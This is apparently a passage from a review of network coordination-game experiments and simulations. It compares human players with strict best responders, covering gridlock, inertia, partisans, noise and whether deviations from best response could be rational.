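*Coordination on Networks* (Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues, 2013) found a different mismatch when people chose between a risky option and a safe one. Two players earned 5 points each if both chose the risky option and 3 each if both chose the safe one. If they chose differently, the safe player earned 4 and the risky player 1. Everyone had five neighbours, so the risky option was the best response only if at least four neighbours chose it.

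Four groups of 20 students each played 30 rounds on four networks. Two networks were random. The other two each consisted of four cliques of five, with every player linked to everyone in their own clique and to one outsider.

On average, 85 per cent of the students started on the risky option. When simulated best responders started from the same point, the number choosing that option ended up differing by about 31 per cent between the two kinds of network. The paper is inconsistent about which network had more. It was probably the cliques, because a clique that starts entirely on the risky option stays on it under best response. Each member has four neighbours inside the clique who choose that option, whatever the outsiders do.

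The students' choices did not differ significantly between the two kinds of network, and almost everyone soon chose the risky option on both. The predicted gap also disappeared when Antonioni and colleagues simulated players who followed the rule they had observed in the students.

That rule was much smoother than best response. A best responder's probability of choosing the risky option jumps from 0 to 100 per cent once enough neighbours choose it. Among the students, crossing this threshold raised the probability by only 7 to 9 percentage points. Their own previous choice mattered far more. Other things equal, a student who had just chosen the risky option was 50 to 57 points more likely to choose it than one who had not. This could reflect inertia or lasting differences between people.

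Inertia can stop a few lapses from spreading. With three risky neighbours and two safe ones, a best responder leaves the risky option to earn 18 points instead of 17, and may set off further switches. A player with inertia often stays with the risky option. Gridlock still occurred in two of the eight games on the clique network, which ended with cliques on different options.

Gradual adjustment also prevented many failures in *Effects of Network Characteristics on Reaching the Payoff-Dominant Equilibrium in Coordination Games* (Buskens and Snijders, 2015), which simulated a similar game on 112,614 networks of up to 25 players. When players moved simultaneously and always chose the best response, 9.4 per cent of starts led to endless flipping between two states, and some others ended in a stable mixture. In another version, players began by choosing at random and shifted their probabilities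 by a tenth each round towards the best response, and only 2.3 per cent of runs ended in a mixture.

### How groups of seven got unstuck

*Escape from fraught states in a coordination game* (Tabor, Smith and Dankowicz, 2024) made consensus itself the goal, which these experiments did not reward. Seven players had five minutes to move their sliders to the same end of a bar. They could see a percentage that measured how far they and their neighbours agreed, but not one another's sliders.

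One network had two branches. A player at the top was linked to the head of each branch, and each head was linked to two more players at the tips. Suppose the branches settle at opposite ends:

- The tips see 100 per cent agreement.
- Each head sees 100 per cent if the top player is on the same side and 50 per cent otherwise.
- The top player sees 33 per cent at either end.

Nobody can raise their own percentage by crossing alone, so the group is in gridlock. In 19 of 63 rounds on this network, groups spent more than a tenth of the round in gridlock. They still reached consensus in 16 of those 19 rounds.

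Typically, the top player hovered around the middle while the group was stuck, then moved to one end at about the same time as the branch at the opposite end crossed over. Agreement in that branch fell before it rose, because when a head crosses to join the top player, agreement drops from 50 per cent to zero for the head and from 100 per cent to zero for both tips. Agreement recovers only when the tips follow.

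Tabor and colleagues reproduced the main features of the escape with a model that had no memory or planning, so the escape need not have been a deliberate sacrifice. At random moments, each simulated player turned round if the slider was more than halfway to one end and agreement was below half. Even players who moved entirely at random produced some dip in agreement. People may still have used memory or strategy, but the escapes alone do not show that they did.

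Successful rounds took longer on a complete graph, which has no gridlock, than on the branching network, averaging 87.0 seconds compared with 61.6. An online sample showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not significant (p = 0.07). The comparison excludes failed rounds. The result may also depend on the display, because a player who sees only one average for the whole group can hardly tell what effect their own move has had. Players who can see each neighbour's colour would have this problem less.

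### People and best responders compared

The table compares people with strict best responders, who follow the majority rule and keep their colour at a tie. When players were paid only for unanimity, most were indifferent between the colours, so the majority rule is a stand-in for best response in those cases.

| Situation | Strict best responders | People |
|---|---|---|
| Gridlock | Stay stuck for ever | Reached consensus in 16 of 19 rounds with long gridlock (Tabor and colleagues). On the ring, three of three groups escaped with a small bonus and none of three with a large one (Mäs and Helbing) |
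| One partisan in a group of seven | If the bonus is large enough to make the partisan a stubborn agent, the group can agree only on that player's colour | Agreed about as fast as groups without a partisan, and on the partisan's colour in 73 per cent of agreements (Gaisbauer and colleagues) |
| Opposed partisans in two cohesive camps | Never agree if everyone starts on the preferred colour | Agreed in 17 of 36 games where the typical player had at least as many links inside the camp as outside (Kearns and colleagues) |
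| False reports, with two cohesive factions | Never agree without noise, so false reports can only help | Agreed in 24 of 72 games without noise and 9 of 72 with 10 per cent noise (Jones and Christakis) |

People often did better than best responders where gridlock was the obstacle. They switched colour before most of their neighbours had, or tried the other colour to see what would happen. But players who respond to a single dissenting neighbour also respond to a false report of one, which may be why noise hurt them.

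Jones and Christakis observed that players often changed colour even when none of their neighbours had. One group of ordinary players held their less-liked colour only 61 per cent of the time, even when all four neighbours were on it. Consensus required a whole faction of eight to hold its less-liked colour at once, while the other faction also held steady. If eight such players acted independently, all eight would be on that colour together only about 2 per cent of the time.

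Inertia causes delay in a different way. According to the equation that Hajaj and colleagues fitted to their regular players, a player with three of five neighbours on the other colour has about a 7 per cent chance of switching in the next second, so following the majority takes 13 or 14 seconds on average. Four such switches, each made only after the one before, would take up most of a 60-second game. The equation also implies that among ten players who already agree with all their neighbours, one switches needlessly every seven or eight seconds on average.

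### Could the departures be rational?

Much of this behaviour may be sensible under a unanimity payoff. A player who tries the unpopular colour loses nothing until everyone else agrees, and the switch may help break a deadlock.

The rates of departure fit this view. Only 4 to 8 per cent of choices departed from best response in Zurich and Hong Kong, where departing cost money. In the groups of seven studied by Gaisbauer and colleagues, where only consensus paid, the majority-with-inertia rule mispredicted about one in four choices by indifferent players. The comparison is loose because those groups stopped playing once they agreed, so their data lack the long settled periods that raise the rate of best response in Zurich and Hong Kong.

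Even a departure that loses money now can raise a player's total earnings if it helps change the consensus. In the second Hong Kong game, a member of the blue camp earned 29 points a round in a red consensus and would have earned 71 in a blue one. With 100 rounds left, ten rounds of protest would lose 290 points, while 90 rounds of blue consensus would bring in an extra 3,780. Protest would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of such a change by about eight percentage points. One protester among 20 might not manage that, but several together might. Deviations became rarer as the sessions went on, perhaps because players had less to gain from protest as time ran out, or just because they learned to make fewer mistakes.

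Strategy is a less convincing explanation for the Zurich deviations. The players did not know how many rounds remained, how the network was arranged or what their neighbours earned, so they had little basis for a plan. They deviated mostly when doing so reduced their payoff only slightly. Some of these deviations were probably mistakes or trial and error.

Needless switching under a unanimity payoff is the hardest departure from best response to classify. If a player's neighbours all share their colour but the game continues, trying the other colour could be reasonable, but it could also break up the side that was about to win. The player cannot tell which is the case, and researchers cannot tell from a record of colour changes whether the player reasoned this through or was merely impatient.
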